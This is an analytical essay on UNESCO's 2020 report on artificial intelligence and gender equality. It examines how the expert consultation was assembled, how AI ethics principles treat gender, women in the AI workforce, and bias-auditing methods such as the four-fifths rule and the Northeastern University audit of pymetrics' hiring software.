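# UNESCO's 2020 Report on Artificial Intelligence and Gender Equality

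## How the Dialogue came about and who was consulted, 2019 to August 2020

UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence and Gender Equality* (2020) is a report of about 50 pages on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects equality between women and men, and what companies, governments and campaigners should do about it. It is still of interest because few statements of AI ethics dealt directly with gender when it appeared, and because UNESCO was then drafting a global standard on AI ethics, which its member states adopted in 2021 with a chapter on gender.

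### UNESCO and what it can ask of states

UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, is a UN agency based in Paris. Under its constitution of November 1945, its purpose is to contribute to peace through cooperation between nations in education, science and culture. Its member states govern it through a General Conference, which meets every two years and gives each state one vote. A permanent staff, the Secretariat, does the daily work. The report came from the Secretariat's Division for Gender Equality, whose director was Saniye Gülser Corat. The division was close to the top of the organisation. Corat (2012), in *Strategic axis of UNESCO for women's empowerment*, described it as part of the office of the Director-General.

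Gender equality has been one of UNESCO's two global priorities since 2008 (Africa is the other). The member states decided this unanimously in 2007, according to a later account by UNESCO. UNESCO's *Priority Gender Equality* (2009) describes two ways of pursuing the priority: running programmes specifically about gender, and "mainstreaming", which means considering gender in every other programme. Mainstreaming covers the standards that UNESCO writes for its member states, so the gender division had good reason to take an interest in a text on AI ethics.

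What such a text can require of states depends on its legal form. Under UNESCO's constitution, contained in its *Manual of the General Conference* (1996), the General Conference can adopt two kinds of instrument for its members. A convention needs a two-thirds majority and binds the states that ratify it. A recommendation needs only a simple majority, and the duties it places on states are procedural. Within a year of the session's close, each government must submit the text to whichever of its authorities have power over the subject. The General Conference then considers states' reports on what they have done. No state has to pass a law, and the constitution forbids UNESCO to intervene in matters that are essentially domestic. The 2021 standard (hereafter "the Recommendation") is a recommendation in this legal sense. In its published text, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial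 Intelligence* (2022), the General Conference asks states to apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis".

The 2020 report ranks even lower. No member state voted on it, and its imprint carries a notice that the opinions in it are those of the authors and do not commit UNESCO. The notice is routine, but it matters here because UNESCO's name on the cover could easily lead readers to mistake the contents for UNESCO policy.

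### From "I'd Blush if I Could" to a cancelled conference

The Dialogue has its origins in an earlier publication, *I'd Blush if I Could*, which West, Kraut and Chew (2019) wrote for EQUALS, a partnership of governments, companies and non-profit groups that promotes gender balance in the technology sector. The German development ministry paid for it. The publication discusses women's lack of digital skills and the female voices of digital assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, and treats the two as connected.

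The main finding on skills is that the gap between women and men widens as the task gets harder. Women in many countries are 25 per cent less likely than men to be able to use digital technology for basic purposes, such as putting a simple formula into a spreadsheet. Men are about four times as likely to have advanced skills such as programming. The ratio given for patents is thirteen to one. It seems to come from the G20 group of large economies, where women generate 7 per cent of patents in information technology. The worldwide share is given as 2 per cent, which would make the ratio far worse. The most striking figure, and the least certain, is an estimate by Silicon Valley recruiters that women often make up less than 1 per cent of applicants for technical jobs in AI and data science.

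The proportion of women taking advanced degrees in computing is lowest in countries with high levels of gender equality, such as those in Europe, and highest in countries in the Arab region, where equality is low. The authors call this the ICT (information and communication technology) gender equality paradox. If they are right, general progress towards equality will not necessarily bring more women into a country's computing courses.

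"I'd Blush If I Could" takes its title from Siri's reply to a user who called it a bitch. In the part on voice assistants, West and colleagues drew on the news site Quartz, whose reporters tried sexual insults and demands on four leading assistants in 2017. The assistants dodged the abuse or answered playfully, and almost never objected. Siri told the user to stop only after eight sexual provocations in a row. About 17,000 people then signed a petition asking the companies to change this, and by April 2019 Siri responded to being called a bitch with "I don't know how to respond to that". West and colleagues thought this a small improvement, since the assistants still hardly ever labelled abuse as abuse. Their evidence is good on what the assistants replied, but thinner on how such replies affect the way people treat women, where they write mostly of risks.

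In the foreword to the 2020 report, Corat writes that the bias in the assistants has its roots in unequal digital education, and that the shortage of women in technical teams, in senior management and on company boards makes it worse. She also notes that more than 600 media reports covered the paper, including in *The New York Times*, *Le Monde* and *Der Spiegel*, a remarkable number for a policy paper on digital skills. In November 2019 she discussed the paper on stage at the Web Summit, a technology fair in Lisbon with over 70,000 participants.

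The publication date of *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019) is unclear. Corat gives March 2019, but EQUALS's announcement gives 22 May, and the current text describes tests from April of that year. Most likely, a first version appeared in March and a revised one in May.

In the same month as the Web Summit, UNESCO's member states decided that a standard on the ethics of AI should take the form of a recommendation. Their resolution, quoted in UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), called such a standard "timely and relevant". The vote was unanimous, according to Corat, and the draft was due at the next General Conference in November 2021. The gender division had two years to make its case and a publication that had already drawn an audience.

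UNESCO first planned a conference for International Women's Day. At the end of January it sent invitations for Saturday 7 March, under the title "The Private Sector Takes Action: Gender Equality and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" (UNESCO, 2020). Corat's foreword gives a slightly different title, phrased as a question about what solutions the private sector can offer. Both titles focus on companies. The German government and Google ("Google-Exponent" in the foreword) provided the funding. UNESCO had to cancel the conference after COVID-19 reached Europe.

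### How UNESCO gathered the answers

Because the conference could not be rescheduled, the division turned it into a remote consultation called the Global Dialogue on Gender Equality and AI (the Dialogue), which is unrelated to the UN's later Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UNESCO wanted the Dialogue to help remove gender bias from AI devices, data and algorithms, help bring more women into technical jobs and boardrooms, and help the industry write ethical principles that take account of gender.

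The division wrote eight questions and put them to invited experts, who could answer in writing or in a video interview, which the division recorded and transcribed. Corat thanks the experts for talking "to me", so she seems to have conducted the interviews herself. The report does not show which answers were written. The format can affect an answer, because an interviewer can press for detail when a reply is vague, and colleagues can review a company's written reply before it is sent.

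An outside consultant, Jennifer Breslin, did the additional research and wrote the draft. Breslin heads Futuristas, an organisation that campaigns for wider access to science, technology and the arts. She had already worked on the subject with the division, contributing to the chapter on voice assistants in *I'd Blush if I Could*. The German side was also largely the same. Corat had conceived the earlier project with Norman Schraepel of the German Agency for International Cooperation, and she describes the 2020 report as the last product of a three-year partnership with the German government. The report is better read as a sequel by much the same people, with the same backer, than as a fresh inquiry that might have overturned the first.

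Corat and Breslin met in Manhattan in March, and Corat signed the report's foreword on 26 August 2020. The report came out in September, according to AI-Regulation's *UNESCO – Gender Equality and Artificial Intelligence*.

The report combines the experts' answers with Breslin's own reading, which is cited in 152 notes. A reader can usually tell the two apart because the text names the expert wherever it uses an answer. But readers can't check how the answers were used, because the report prints neither the eight questions nor the full answers. It often uses phrases such as "most participants" and "a number of experts" without giving counts. Nobody outside the project can tell whether an expert who isn't mentioned on some point disagreed, had no view, or didn't answer the question.

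### The seventeen experts

The foreword lists 17 people with their posts. Sorted by employer, the list looks like this:

| Employer | Number | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | Lori Foster, Sara Kassir, Frida Polli and Kelly Trindel (pymetrics); Getnet Aseffa (iCog Labs); Maria Axente (PwC United Kingdom); Daniela Braga (DefinedCrowd); Christine Chow (Federated Hermes); Mike McCawley (IBM) |
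| Non-profit groups | 4 | Samara Banno, Allison Gardner and Elizabeth Stocks (Women Leading in AI); Saralyn Mark (iGIANT) |
| US universities | 4 | Rediet Abebe (Harvard); Margaret Burnett (Oregon State); Londa Schiebinger (Stanford); Genevieve Macfarlane Smith (Berkeley) |

Some of these names recur throughout the report. Among the academics, Abebe was a junior fellow at Harvard, Burnett studies how women and men differ in their use of software, and Schiebinger is a historian of science who works on sex and gender analysis in research and engineering. Smith was associate director of a centre for equity and gender at Berkeley's business school. Gardner co-founded Women Leading in AI, a think tank concerned with bias in algorithms. In business, Braga founded a company that supplies training data for AI, Axente led work on responsible AI at the consultancy PwC, Chow followed technology companies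 for an investment manager, and Aseffa ran an AI firm in Ethiopia.

The 17 experts represented only 12 organisations, because four worked for pymetrics, a company that sells AI software for screening job applicants, and three belonged to Women Leading in AI. The body of the report names only 12 of the experts, one from each organisation. Kassir is named for pymetrics and Gardner for Women Leading in AI, while their five colleagues appear only in the foreword. Perhaps each group sent in a joint answer. Either way, it is unclear how broad a view held by "most" of the experts was, since nine people are a majority of 17 and two organisations could supply seven of the nine.

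UNESCO does not explain how it chose the experts or how many others it asked. A UNESCO article from that summer, which India Education Diary reprinted as *Building Partnerships to Mitigate Bias in AI*, refers only to "selected participants". It also says that in July 2020 Corat sat on a panel, chaired by Smith, at the launch of a guide to AI bias from Smith's centre at Berkeley. The report lists that guide among useful initiatives. There is nothing improper in finding experts through existing contacts, and it is common, but people found that way are likely to share many assumptions.

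Several of those consulted also had their own tools or programs for addressing the problems under discussion. Pymetrics audits its own hiring software for fairness, IBM has a free toolkit for detecting bias, and iGIANT awards a seal to companies that consider gender in their designs. The report's descriptions of all three rely mainly on the word of the people responsible for them. They are a useful guide to what existed in 2020, but they don't establish whether the products worked.

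The list is narrow for a "global" dialogue. Aseffa is the only person on it whose employer was based outside North America and Europe, although Chow's job covered Asia and emerging markets. It includes nobody from a government, regulator or trade union, and nobody representing people refused a job or loan because of an AI system. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose assistants had prompted the discussion, are also missing. Member states later wrote in the preamble to the Recommendation that low- and middle-income countries "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate", which was also true of the Dialogue.

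A panel like this can still show that a method exists, or that a certain kind of failure has occurred at least once, because one informed person is enough to establish either. Experts can also point out problems that outsiders would miss, and agreement among people with different interests is some evidence that they are right. But 17 invited people cannot show how common a problem is. If most of them want more ethics training for engineers, that shows that well-placed people in the field thought it was lacking. It would take a survey to find out what share of engineers lacked it, and different participants to learn the views of women in Lagos or Dhaka.

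UNESCO answers part of this in the introduction, where it says the report is not comprehensive and calls it "a starting point for conversation and action", with a particular focus on the private sector. This is a reasonable defence of the scope, since companies build most of the systems in question and the cancelled conference had been about companies from the start. But that focus does not explain why nearly half of the panel's company participants came from a single firm.

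## What the report found on gender in AI principles

By 2020, companies, governments and campaign groups had published dozens of short statements of AI ethics principles, setting out values that AI should respect, such as fairness, privacy and transparency. UNESCO's main finding was that direct references to gender equality in these principles are "scarce". This finding comes mostly from reading documents, so the narrowness of the expert panel matters less here than elsewhere in the report.

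### The reading behind the finding

Breslin began with four overviews. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center analysed 36 documents in 2020, and Jobin, Ienca and Vayena published a similar survey in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. The AI Ethics Lab, a research centre, produced a guide for comparing principles. UNESCO's own overview differs from the others because the document cited for it is the first draft of the Recommendation, which proposes its own principles.

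Breslin then read a sample of texts from six organisations: the engineers' association IEEE, the EU, UNESCO, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), Microsoft and IBM. UNESCO does not explain why it chose these organisations or count how many of the texts refer to gender. An annex gives examples from seven bodies, including two outside the sample, but none from IBM. Microsoft's entry covers its fairness principle, although UNESCO acknowledges in a note that the principle never mentions gender or women, who appear only as images in a video about it. The description of references to gender as "scarce" is therefore Breslin's judgement, supported by examples but not by a measured rate.

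All 36 documents in the Harvard study included something on fairness and non-discrimination. This gives some weight to UNESCO's finding that AI principles addressed discrimination in general but not gender in particular.

### Where the texts place gender

UNESCO sorts the references by how directly they concern gender. Explicit references name gender or women. They occur in provisions on privacy, accessibility or the make-up of development teams, sometimes in a background section or in the middle of a long list. Most fall under fairness, which has no settled definition for algorithms. Collett and Dillon, in a 2019 report for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, found more than twenty definitions in academic work. Some compare results for whole groups, such as the share of women and of men who get a loan. Others require that two similar applicants get the same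 answer. A lender can meet one definition and fail the other, so a promise of fairness to women commits it to little until it picks a definition.

Implicit references leave the reader to assume that women are among the "groups" a text protects or the people it hopes to benefit. The Asilomar AI Principles, which AI researchers drew up in 2017, state that the technology should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". The Partnership on AI, a body of companies and non-profit groups, uses almost the same words. A product with a hundred million male users and ten million female users could meet this standard, because it concerns only the total number of people who benefit.

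UNESCO also saw a problem with the common principle of "human values", which Harvard's *Principled Artificial Intelligence* defines partly by prevailing social norms. Where those norms keep women out of paid work, a system could follow the principle and still discriminate. UNESCO asks how to reconcile this with international agreements on women's rights, but does not answer the question.

UNESCO argues that principles such as transparency, accountability and privacy involve gender even though they have no evident link with it, because an AI system includes the people who build and use it and the laws that govern it. Burnett gave the clearest example, which is that people can detect a system's gender bias only if its reasoning is explained in a way that those without money or a long education can follow. The argument is persuasive for transparency, but it is less useful for sorting texts,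 because if every principle involves gender, then every text addresses it. The finding that AI principles rarely address gender therefore has to rest on explicit references to gender.

The annex shows that much depends on where those references appear. Under the OECD's principle on inclusive growth, people who develop and use AI should seek good outcomes "such as" greater creativity, a protected environment and "reducing economic, social, gender and other inequalities". Because gender appears only within one of these examples, a government could honour the principle by funding environmental research and do nothing for women. *The Gender Code*, a 2025 review of international AI rules by the political scientist Cupać, found that this is the only mention of gender in the OECD text, even after its revision in 2024.

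UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, puts gender in the title of its fourth principle, "Ensure a Genderless, Unbiased AI". The text below lists gender first among the biases that designers should identify and not pass on, along with race, sexual orientation and age. This duty is firmer than the OECD's but purely negative, and the principle doesn't cover who designs the systems or who gains from them. "Genderless" is also an awkward goal, because an auditor checking whether a hiring tool turns away more women than men has to record which applicants are women.

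The strongest wording in the annex comes from the board of UN agency heads. It wants all UN programmes that build countries' AI skills to be "gender transformative", meaning they should change the norms and power relations behind inequality. Here at least it is clear who has to act, but the duty covers only the UN's own programmes and no AI products. At the other extreme, an entry from the IEEE describes a court case in which a defendant named Loomis complained that a sentencing tool had wrongly taken his sex into account, because it rated men as a higher risk. This entry refers explicitly to gender but has little to do with equality for women, and a scan that collects mentions will pick up both entries.

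### What the experts had seen

The experts' answers were consistent with the documents. When UNESCO asked whether any principles or standards dealt successfully with gender equality, Braga said that none existed. Smith had not seen any and called it "a big gap". Abebe thought that existing guidelines did too little to distribute AI's benefits and limit its harms. Kassir wanted the law to define terms such as "ethical" and "de-biased". Her employer, pymetrics, stood to gain from a definition that its own software could meet, but she was right that a buyer cannot compare two "de-biased" products if each seller decides what the word means.

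Participants named some frameworks as encouraging, including the EU's ethics guidelines, the UN human rights framework, the Asilomar principles, and those of Google, the Partnership on AI and the Australian government. The list is surprising because the human rights framework is not about AI, and UNESCO itself uses Asilomar and the Partnership on AI as examples of wording that includes women only by implication. Either the experts were praising these texts for their general ambition, or their standards were low.

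### A principle of its own

UNESCO first recommends that women and experts on gender equality help develop AI principles, from the first draft through to monitoring. A woman who writes software is not automatically an expert on gender inequality, and UNESCO warns the industry against treating her as its spokesperson on the subject.

UNESCO also says gender equality should be a stand-alone principle, an argument it takes from an April 2020 working document for the Recommendation. Principles on bias address only flaws in algorithms, in the data used to train them and in the decisions people make with them. Even if a company removed every such flaw, women could still be a small minority of its developers and managers, and girls could still lack the training that leads to those jobs.

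This is a good argument against treating gender as a subtopic of bias. It is a weaker argument for a single separate principle, since a text could cover the same issues under education and employment. Ethnic minorities and disabled people can also make the same complaint about who builds AI, and UNESCO does not explain why gender alone should have its own principle.

Intersectionality, the way sexism, racism and other forms of discrimination combine in one person's experience, makes the problem harder. Abebe warned that people can write principles for women "with specific kinds of women in mind". Cupać cites a 2018 study in which Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial face analysis software misclassified dark-skinned women far more often than light-skinned men. An average for all women would have hidden how badly the software worked for some of them. A stand-alone principle that treats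 women as one group could also hide differences among them, so UNESCO asks for attention to these differences whether or not a text mentions gender.

UNESCO argues that gender receives less attention when it appears in a preamble or a long list, and also when it is "everywhere and therefore nowhere". A separate principle on gender guards against this, but it can let whoever handles the other principles ignore gender. *Is gender surviving Africa’s AI policy boom?*, published in September 2026 by APC, a network of civil society groups, describes a similar problem. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy has a dedicated focus on gender equality and recommends impact assessments. APC considers this progress, but says gender "cannot sit primarily within an inclusion section" while officials decide on infrastructure, investment and public procurement elsewhere.

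UNESCO in effect recommends both giving gender its own principle and spelling out what each of the other principles means for women. It has long used this two-track approach in its own programmes. The approach is sensible, but it will work only if someone is responsible for acting and someone else checks that they have. UNI Global Union put gender in the title of a principle, but the passage in the report's annex doesn't assign either role.

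### Harm, visibility and empowerment

UNESCO wants a gender principle to serve three aims. The most familiar is avoiding harm, which can mean abandoning a system. UNESCO's example is Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which stayed biased after several attempts to fix it. According to Cupać, the tool had learned from past hires, who were mostly men, and marked down résumés that mentioned women's organisations.

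UNESCO uses "making the invisible visible" to mean correcting omissions. Some omissions are in the data. Only 17 per cent of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, and many AI systems are trained on text from the internet. Other omissions occur earlier, when people decide which problems AI should solve. For example, a health company might never think of building a product for a women's illness. An audit of its existing products would not find this omission, because it is not a bias in any algorithm the company has produced.

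Empowerment means using AI to improve women's position, for instance by detecting patterns of discrimination or helping combat violence. UNESCO mentions software that helps employers reword job advertisements to appeal to a wider range of people.

These aims can conflict with other values, and UNESCO asks for the conflicts to be discussed openly. The clearest is between representative data and privacy. If a system works badly for a group because few of its members are in the training data, the obvious remedy is to collect more data about them. Buolamwini, whom UNESCO quotes, points out that this raises problems of consent and privacy, and that sorting people by race and gender builds those categories into the technology. Monitoring online abuse can also turn into censorship. UNESCO asks what process should settle such conflicts and how to stop women from losing out in them, but it doesn't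 propose a procedure, which someone drafting principles would have needed.

The experts were most cautious about empowerment. UNESCO had asked them about "emancipatory AI", meaning systems that redress gender inequality. Gardner wanted people to understand the limits of technology. Smith thought the idea could be dangerous. She drew on the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's term "techno-benevolence", which describes how people find a system's prejudices harder to detect when its declared purpose is to do good. A tool sold as a cure for bias therefore needs at least as much testing as any other.

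Kassir, who sells hiring software, cautioned that customers sometimes overestimate what it can do for equality. She said it handles only the first stage of a career, and that training, promotion and workplace culture also matter. Her caution is candid, but it also protects the seller from blame if a client's workforce stays mostly male.

### The feminist critique

UNESCO's report takes the word "emancipatory" from Paz Peña and Joana Varon, who wrote in 2019 about "decolonising" AI and wanted systems that would undermine consumerism as well as misogyny and racism. Some pages later, the report uses the word in a much less political sense, applying it to pymetrics' hiring software, a commercial product for large employers.

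Among feminist writers, UNESCO relies most on the anthropologist Sareeta Amrute. She objects that people who write AI ethics usually set general rules from the top down, and designers then build for a "standard user". Anyone who differs from that user fares worse, while the system still looks neutral. Amrute would start with particular situations and the people in them, ask whose knowledge counts, and hold designers accountable for what their algorithms do.

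Taken seriously, this is an objection to UNESCO's main remedy, a stand-alone principle on gender. Such a principle would add one more general rule to a list without changing how anyone writes the list. UNESCO seems partly aware of this. In its summary, UNESCO asks drafters to treat gender equality as a way of thinking and "not a checklist", and to bring in feminist theory instead of merely adding women as a target group. The summary does not describe what principles written that way would look like.

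The closest thing to a model is the Feminist Internet Principles, which UNESCO suggests adapting by replacing "Internet" with "AI". They cover consent, anonymity and control over one's personal data, and they challenge the profit motive in technology. The summary of recommendations does not address the profit motive. Feminist groups later wrote principles specifically for AI, such as APC's *Feminist guiding principles and commitments for global AI governance*, a July 2026 text by the Gender in Digital Coalition.

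### Later studies

Cupać offers the closest check on the 2020 finding, because she also looked for explicit and implicit references. Her main texts, in order of date, compare as follows:

| Text | Year | Explicit references to gender |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | 2019 | One, in a list of inequalities |
| G20 AI Principles | 2019 | The same one, copied from the OECD |
| UNESCO Recommendation | 2021 | A policy chapter of its own |
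| G7 Hiroshima principles and code of conduct | 2023 | None |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | In the recitals, and in provisions on expert panels and voluntary codes |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 2024 | One article, on equality "including gender equality" |

Cupać sees a shift over time from implicit to explicit treatment of gender. The dates only partly support this. The G7 left gender out two years after UNESCO gave it a chapter, and the EU's ethics guidelines already referred to it in 2019. The kind of organisation seems to matter at least as much as the year. The economic groupings wrote little about gender, while bodies with a human rights mandate wrote more. Cupać found that most of the texts do not address intersectionality.

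The Global Center on AI Governance (2024), a South African think tank, found government frameworks on gender and AI in only 24 countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) explains that this figure comes from a long questionnaire that a researcher in each of 138 countries answered between November 2023 and February 2024. It also cautions that a low score may reflect a country's early stage of AI use or limited capacity rather than indifference.

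Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI* cites a 2025 study by UN Women with the same numbers, in which 24 of 138 countries referred to gender in a national AI strategy and 18 had substantive measures. UN News (2026) repeated the figures in June. The figures match so closely that UN Women probably used the think tank's data, so the two should not count as independent confirmation.

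By then the figures were also out of date. The think tank's second survey, which runs to September 2025, found frameworks on gender in 55 of 135 countries, 29 of them new. The Global Center on AI Governance's July 2026 announcement, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, reported any evidence of implementation for only 24 of the 55, or 44 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for frameworks on all subjects.

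Regional work is consistent with this. The Asian Development Bank found that most national AI strategies in Asia and the Pacific do not explicitly consider gender equality, according to Global Government Forum's *Asian Development Bank calls on governments to harness AI for gender equality*. APC compared how 24 national and seven international frameworks treat online violence against women, and found critical gaps in protection and enforcement.

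These studies all cover governments and international bodies, so they cannot show whether companies' principles have changed since 2020. On public policy, they support UNESCO's findings up to early 2024. Explicit references to gender have since become much more common, though still in a minority of countries, and even fewer governments act on them. Cupać doubts that even these references will last, citing the Trump administration's efforts to remove gender and fairness from AI governance.

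## What the report found on the AI workforce and company practice

When UNESCO asked about gender equality in AI, most of the experts talked about jobs. They seemed to agree that the industry must hire more women, but that hiring alone will not be enough.

### Hiring women and keeping them

Gardner's reason was that companies can hire women without giving them any influence over the product. She complained of "ethics-washing", in which a firm puts women in peripheral roles for appearances, and wanted a requirement that women be among the people who develop and code the systems. The only figure UNESCO gives for women's share of a workforce is 42 per cent, at Braga's company, DefinedCrowd. UNESCO considers this probably the best result among the participants, but it covers the whole staff, so the engineers could still have been mostly men.

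UNESCO's report gives no figure for women's share of the AI industry workforce as a whole, and figures for related fields are a poor substitute. *The effects of AI on the working lives of women* (OECD, 2022) repeats a 2019 figure of 29 per cent for women's share of research and development posts in science, but this covers all the sciences and cannot be used to work out the share in AI.

Smith, Braga and Axente were more concerned with what happens to women after they join a company. Smith used "brotopia", from the title of Emily Chang's 2018 book about Silicon Valley, to describe workplaces that are toxic for women. If a company drives women out as fast as it recruits them, their number will not grow, however fair its recruitment. Axente recommended mentoring and coaching, but thought equality would ultimately depend on who holds power in an organisation.

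Smith also wanted social scientists and gender experts on the teams that build, manage and use AI. This is a separate goal from hiring more women, since being a woman does not make an engineer a gender expert.

Many technology companies blame the shortage of women on the "pipeline", meaning that few women study science and engineering, so few are available to hire. UNESCO lists overemphasis on this explanation among the failures of earlier efforts, because it leaves out companies' own failure to attract and keep qualified women. *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (Drage and Mackereth, 2022) makes a similar criticism, drawing on a 2019 report from the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York. That report found that talk of the pipeline diverts attention from harassment, unfair pay and exclusionary hiring.

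The two explanations are compatible, and UNESCO itself recommends better science education for girls. UNESCO doesn't have the figures needed to tell which matters more in a particular company: how many qualified women apply, how many get offers and how long they stay. Recruiters cited in *I'd Blush if I Could* roughly estimated that very few women apply for technical AI jobs, which favours the pipeline explanation.

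Gardner, speaking for Women Leading in AI, said that positive action "may" be needed. Positive action means lawful measures that help an underrepresented group overcome a disadvantage, such as the scholarships UNESCO recommends for women who study AI. Gardner distinguished equality from fairness in the sense of equal treatment. If companies treated everyone alike from now on, the obstacles that already keep women out would remain. UNESCO does not discuss the usual objection, that such measures are unfair to the individual men who lose a place.

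UNESCO advises companies to review who gets the assignments that lead to promotion, and to publish data on women's positions, pay and promotion rates. It recommends training on bias but doubts that training can undo deep-seated norms. McCawley said that IBM requires each employee to do at least 30 hours of training a year, and that completed training counts towards promotion and assignment to new projects.

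### Checking a system for bias

Smith, Schiebinger and Chow all complained that AI principles lack guidance on how to apply them. Gardner offered the fullest solution, an algorithmic impact assessment that a company would complete before releasing a system. The company would first publish how many women and men were on the project team, and in which roles. It would state whether it had tested its data for gender bias and how it had dealt with any it found, and report fairness tests of the system's results, using a tool such as IBM's free AI Fairness 360. It would then describe the system's likely effects on jobs, skills and the people it is used to assess, and how the company planned to limit any harm. If the assessment revealed a significant risk, the company would need a regulator's approval before release. After release, engineers would periodically rerun the system on its test data to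 check whether the results had drifted.

The proposal's strength comes from requiring approval, but it relies on companies to be honest about their own products. A company that writes its own assessment has an incentive to call a risk insignificant. UNESCO doesn't name a regulator or define "significant". It is also unsure who should do the auditing. It suggests neutral third parties, but adds "(preferably?)".

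Two of the technical tests come from a 2019 article in *Nature* by Tannenbaum, Schiebinger and colleagues. The first, a counterfactual test, changes one fact about a person and leaves everything else the same. For example, men were five times as likely as women to be shown Google advertisements for highly paid executive jobs. To test the algorithm behind the advertisements, engineers would switch each person's recorded gender, run it again and compare the results. If changing "woman" to "man" regularly produces advertisements for better-paid jobs, the algorithm is biased.

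An algorithm may pass a test that switches only the recorded gender and still be biased, because it can infer gender from other details. Amazon's abandoned hiring tool did this with applicants' résumés, so it might well have passed.

The second test, multi-accuracy auditing, looks for groups on which a system makes more mistakes than average, including narrow ones such as elderly Asian men. In one face recognition system, auditors traced errors on darker-skinned women to particular combinations of artificial neurons, which gave engineers a starting point for a fix. In a very small group, though, a few chance errors can look like a pattern.

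Evaluators use Burnett's GenderMag, short for Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier, to examine software's screens and menus. Her research found that women and men differ on average in why they use technology, how they process information, how confident they are in their skills, how they feel about risk, and whether they like to learn by tinkering. An evaluator looks for points where a design suits only one style. For instance, a feature that users can find only by trying out buttons favours people who enjoy experimenting. Burnett says that fixing such "gender inclusiveness bugs" makes software easier for everyone. A designer who forgets that these differences are averages could end up building a "women's version" based on a stereotype.

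Other proposals call for documenting training data and finished systems. A datasheet records how people collected a set of training data, and the sex, ethnicity and location of those the data describes. It can also cover the workers who labelled the data, since their assumptions affect what a system learns. A model card describes a finished system's purpose, performance and any known risk of bias. These documents don't remove bias, but a hospital could learn from a datasheet that a diagnostic system was trained mostly on data from men.

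Google used a cruder method. Before launching a smart speaker and a phone, it asked employees to insult the devices, and encouraged sexist and racist insults, to see how the devices would respond. UNESCO notes that such trials catch obvious cases but can miss subtler ones. Chow said that companies such as Google and IBM had tools that helped to reveal bias, but that evidence on how to remove it was still missing.

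### The four-fifths rule

The most precise test in the report came from pymetrics, which was describing its own product. Kassir explained that the company checks its hiring software for "adverse impact", a systematic disadvantage to one group, using a rule from US employment guidelines of 1978. The rule compares pass rates:

impact ratio = pass rate of the lowest-passing group ÷ pass rate of the highest-passing group

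The ratio must be at least four-fifths, or 0.8. In Kassir's example, 100 men and 100 women take an assessment and 50 men pass, so at least 40 women must pass (0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80). If only 35 women passed, the ratio would be 0.70 and the assessment would fail.

The employer could correct this by passing five more women. It could also pass only 43 men, which would raise the ratio to 0.81 without helping any women. The rule also doesn't account for who applies. If 190 men and 10 women apply and half of each group pass, the ratio is a perfect 1.0, but the employer has 95 men and 5 women to interview.

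A good ratio also doesn't show that the test picks people who can do the job, since choosing people by lottery would easily produce one. A test could even predict performance well for men and badly for women while passing equal shares of both.

Combined groups are a further problem. Suppose that the 200 applicants in Kassir's example are half white and half Black, with these invented results:

| Applicants who pass | Men | Women | Total |
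|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Black | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 40 of 100 |
| Total | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 90 of 200 |

The assessment meets the threshold for both gender and race, with a ratio of 0.80 for each. Yet Black women pass it at a third of the rate of Black men or white women.

The rule has a legal basis, which most definitions of fairness lack. In 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued guidance that employers remain responsible for discrimination when they use AI to select people. The guidance was withdrawn when President Trump took office in January 2025, but the anti-discrimination laws have not changed, according to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*.

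### The outside audit of pymetrics

Four computer scientists from Northeastern University examined the pymetrics software in the summer of 2020, while UNESCO was finishing its report. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked. An employer's best performers in a job, typically 50 to 100 people, played twelve games based on psychological studies. The software learned how their play differed from that of a wider sample, and scored applicants by how closely they played like the best performers. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a separate group, typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had given their gender and ethnicity, and compared pass rates across gender and ethnic groups. If the model failed this test, the company searched for a fairer one.

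The auditors found that the software calculated the ratio correctly and did not use gender or ethnicity to score applicants. They tried to get a biased model through the check with manipulated data, but failed. However, the software would not have stopped an employee from releasing an untested model. To prevent this, Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. They also found that some groups had more missing game results than others, and that the software filled each gap with the median for all players. Filling the gaps in other ways did not substantively change the ratio.

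Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed their audit, but its scope was narrow. They had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Asian women. They did not investigate whether the games predict job performance, which they thought was beyond their expertise. They also could not directly check whether the earlier players resembled the people who would apply for a given job. The audit is good evidence that the software did what the company promised in 2020, but not that the company promised the right thing.

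Pymetrics paid for the work through a grant to the university, in full before it received the results, so it could not withhold money over a bad result. It did have a say in which questions the auditors would not examine. Four of the paper's eight authors were pymetrics employees, including Polli and Trindel, who were also among UNESCO's 17 experts. According to the paper, the company's staff did not alter the audit's methods or results. The university team reached the same verdict in a report without company co-authors, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, although they removed one section at pymetrics' request to protect proprietary information.

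UNESCO anticipated this difficulty, asking who decides what an auditor examines and whether the auditing tools need audits too. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* likewise says that algorithms can make hiring fairer, but warns that nobody can count on this without meaningful standards.

### Claims that AI removes bias

Drage and Mackereth, two researchers at Cambridge, object to the idea of "debiased" hiring itself. They searched the websites and promotional papers of HireVue, Retorio and myInterview, but not Pymetrics, for passages on bias, diversity, race and gender.

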